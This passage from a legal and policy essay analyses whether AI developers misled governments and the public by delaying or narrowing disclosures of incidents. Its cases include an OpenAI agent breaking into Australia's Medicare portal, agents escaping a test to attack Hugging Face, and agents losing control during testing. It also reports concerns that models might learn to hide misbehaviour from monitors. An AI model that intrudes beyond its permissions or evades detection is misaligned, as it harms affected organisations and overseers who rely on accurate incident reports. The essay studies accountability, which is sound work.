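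| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's cyber-intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
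| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |

OpenAI could not have reported the breach before discovering it, so the delay that needs explaining is the 29 days or more between 12 August and 10 September. During that time Services Australia wrongly believed its portal was secure, but not because of anything OpenAI had told it. By the definitions used for the house sale, OpenAI's silence was a pure omission followed by a late disclosure.

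OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that this was the wrong choice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he apologised and called the company's response "not good enough".

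The email is harder to judge. OpenAI sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff would expect to hear from people who had found a weakness, not from a company whose software had exploited one. But OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. It also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. An attentive reader would understand that an intrusion had occurred, so the email does not look like a half-truth about the main fact.

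Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Those complaints don't amount to an accusation that OpenAI had lied.

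KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quoted Kwon's separate explanation for the choice of inbox, which was that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That is a plausible reason to contact Services Australia first, since it could close the portal, and that was the most urgent decision. The AI Safety Institute had different work to do, but it waited nine days mostly because of poor communication inside the government. OpenAI did not ask Services Australia to keep the news from anyone.

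On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would not publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. A company that is open with an agency can therefore stay silent in public partly because the agency wants it to.

*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a HeadTopics repost of a news story and so a weak source, reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach. The meeting would matter if Altman knew about the breach and gave Marles an assurance that was misleading because of it. If Altman had not heard about the breach, or they did not discuss the safety of OpenAI's agents, the meeting was only a missed opportunity.

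Australian law left such disclosures to the companies' discretion, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* in the Czech trade publication Computertrends. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). With a deadline, no one would need to argue about whether silence had deceived anyone. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Medicare breach might not have met that law's definition of an incident, but an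 equivalent deadline would have expired two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

### A count that later goes up

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

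Whether Anthropic's July count of three breaches was deceptive depends mostly on when its staff identified the fourth. If they found it after the July statement, that statement was honest and the higher count in September was a correction. If they already knew of it in July, a reader could reasonably have taken "three" as the full count, just as the buyer in *Junius* took two streets to be all the streets.

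A company can reduce the problem by describing its search along with its count. At the Australian inquiry in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and had found no breach like OpenAI's of Australian government websites. His listeners could tell that this finding came from a search, which might have missed something. Leaving out the breaches elsewhere did not make his answer a half-truth, because he was asked about Australia and those breaches were already public.

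The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. METR said it could be more worried if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer that announces "no incidents" without saying that it barely monitors its agents may mislead people more than one that reports several.

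### What did OpenAI tell California?

California made the most direct accusation of deception on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It called these assurances misleading because OpenAI had broken its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

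If the state can prove this, the assurances were probably half-truths at best. A customer who hears that a company tests its models in a secure environment will assume that the company has no strong evidence that the environment is insecure. A later security failure is not enough to show that the assurances were deceptive, because an honest company can be wrong about its security.

The timing of events and the state of mind of OpenAI's staff are therefore crucial. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Someone who ignored those signs and then praised the company's monitoring would be in a much worse position than someone who missed them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted not monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. That suggests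 some employees knew of a weakness, but not that the people who wrote the public assurances did.

The state also said OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that these are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

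Telling an investigator more than the public isn't necessarily deceptive, but it would be if OpenAI had published a list of incidents in a way that implied the list was complete. According to news reports that an Australian official quoted in an email, by 18 September the company had disclosed six further incidents and had said it would publish others within six or 12 business days, depending on how much investigation they needed. This partly answers the concern, because anyone who read the announcement would know that more incidents might be coming. But they might not have guessed that there were dozens, and the announcement could not have corrected the impression left by earlier statements.

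California also accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the state's complaint that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions". If OpenAI refused to answer, the investigators knew what was missing. A refusal may be unlawful, and it may lead an official to suspect the worst, but it does not deceive her in the way a partial answer presented as complete would.

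OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). When the state issued its subpoena, he had said OpenAI was notifying the affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

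No court has ruled on any of this. The state's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may not show how courts will read SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier accusation did rely on SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's published safety framework required extra safeguards for such a model, including ones to stop it from deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

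According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had explained that the safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability.

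The Midas Project mainly accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise, not of hiding a fact. OpenAI's safety report gave its reading of the framework and its reason for not applying the safeguards. OpenAI published this at release, before the group accused it, which makes it harder to argue that its lawyers came up with the excuse afterwards, as some companies' lawyers did before *SuperValu*.

A better argument is that the framework misled people before the release. If its ordinary meaning was that every high-risk model would get the safeguards, readers who relied on it had a false belief until OpenAI published its narrower reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity first. A court deciding whether OpenAI acted reasonably and in good faith would want to see how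 its staff interpreted the framework before they knew they would have to apply it to GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI also needed to qualify its claim that its model lacked long-range autonomy. The company said it based this conclusion on "proxy evaluations", or indirect tests, and on the judgement of its own experts. It had also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project doubted the conclusion because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had stated only its conclusion, it would have made indirect evidence sound like a direct measurement.

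The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint, about a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments that it had promised, including on "loss of control" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI was obliged to publish those assessments, their absence is easier to prove than a misleading sentence. By the time of this complaint, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

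### AI systems that the government pays for

None of these statements was a request for payment, so *Escobar* would not apply to them by themselves. It could apply if a developer sold its model to the US government and charged for something the contract did not allow it to supply.

Suppose an agency pays $200,000 a month for an AI model. The contract requires the developer to supply the version that passed a security review and to report any unauthorised access by the model within three days. The developer replaces the approved version with a more capable one that nobody has reviewed, but still writes "approved model" on its monthly invoices.

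These invoices are false, so there is little need for the half-truth rule. Invoices that say only "model access" are closer to Triple Canopy's invoices for guards. An official would reasonably assume that the developer was supplying the model the contract called for. A court that reads *Escobar* strictly might want a more specific description, such as a version number.

A developer might instead supply the right version but not report that the model has broken into another organisation's server. The invoice describes the product accurately, so the relator has to argue that, by submitting it, the developer implied it had complied with the reporting rule. If the agency learned of the break-in and kept paying when it could have refused without much harm, the developer would have a strong defence, as Trinity did in *Harman*.

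If the developer argues that a federal testing institute already knew about the incident, under the reasoning in *Bibby* a court should give that little weight, because an institute that only evaluates models has no power to refuse payment. The institute's knowledge should count for more if it told the agency that was paying.

The relator would also have to prove scienter. An engineer who noticed the break-in and a contracts manager who knew the reporting rule might never have spoken to each other. After *Harrison*, the engineer's knowledge might be enough in some courts, but *Escobar* also requires the developer to know that the rule was material to payment. If the relator won, and the court treated three full monthly payments as the government's loss, the developer would owe $1.8 million plus penalties.

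A misleading public safety report would help the relator only if it bore on the agency's decision to pay, so showing that the report broke SB 53 would not be enough.

### When is there a good reason to withhold?

Security is the clearest reason to keep a safety finding from the public. If OpenAI had published the weakness in the Medicare portal before Services Australia fixed it, anyone could have exploited it. According to HeadTopics, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

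But security is also the best argument for telling the operator at once. It is usually a reason to choose the recipients carefully, and rarely a reason to tell nobody. By 12 August at the latest, OpenAI knew about an opening in a government server that the government did not know about. Withholding the details from Services Australia left the portal exposed, even though keeping them off the internet protected it.

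Developers can also protect trade secrets without hiding unfavourable results. A developer can withhold how it trained a model, for example, and still say that the model cheated. METR thought it reasonable for developers to give testers technical details in confidence and to check before publication that reports don't reveal them. If a developer can't explain a result without revealing a secret, it can mark the redaction so that readers know something is missing. It should not leave readers to think that the favourable results are the only ones.

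Withholding unsettled findings is harder to judge. A company that reports every alert will send officials many false alarms, and a first report can wrongly blame a system or frighten the public. Sorting possible incidents also takes work, and OpenAI says it has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on them. A short delay is therefore reasonable when the company does not yet know whether anything happened. Delay is harder to excuse once the company has confirmed an intrusion and is only working out the details.

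A disclosure can also include uncertainty. METR published all three of its numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why it trusted none of them. Kwon took a similar view about Australia, telling the inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He said OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. An incomplete early report doesn't mislead if it says what the company is still checking and the company corrects it when it learns more.

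Uncertainty does not justify publishing only the reassuring evidence. If a developer considers the 6-in-10 result too preliminary to report, it should ask whether the 3-in-10 result, from the same number of attempts, is more reliable. It can withhold both results or publish both with the same caution.

Companies also worry that disclosure will bring punishment. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records, and Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered it otherwise. If regulators treat every voluntary report as a confession, developers will have less reason to search for incidents, for the same reason that Dye's companies gain by looking uninformed. The Australian government is expected to partly protect companies that report promptly from penalties. That protection should cover the incident and any honest mistakes in the first report. If it also covered a misleading account,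 companies could report quickly, say little and still be protected.
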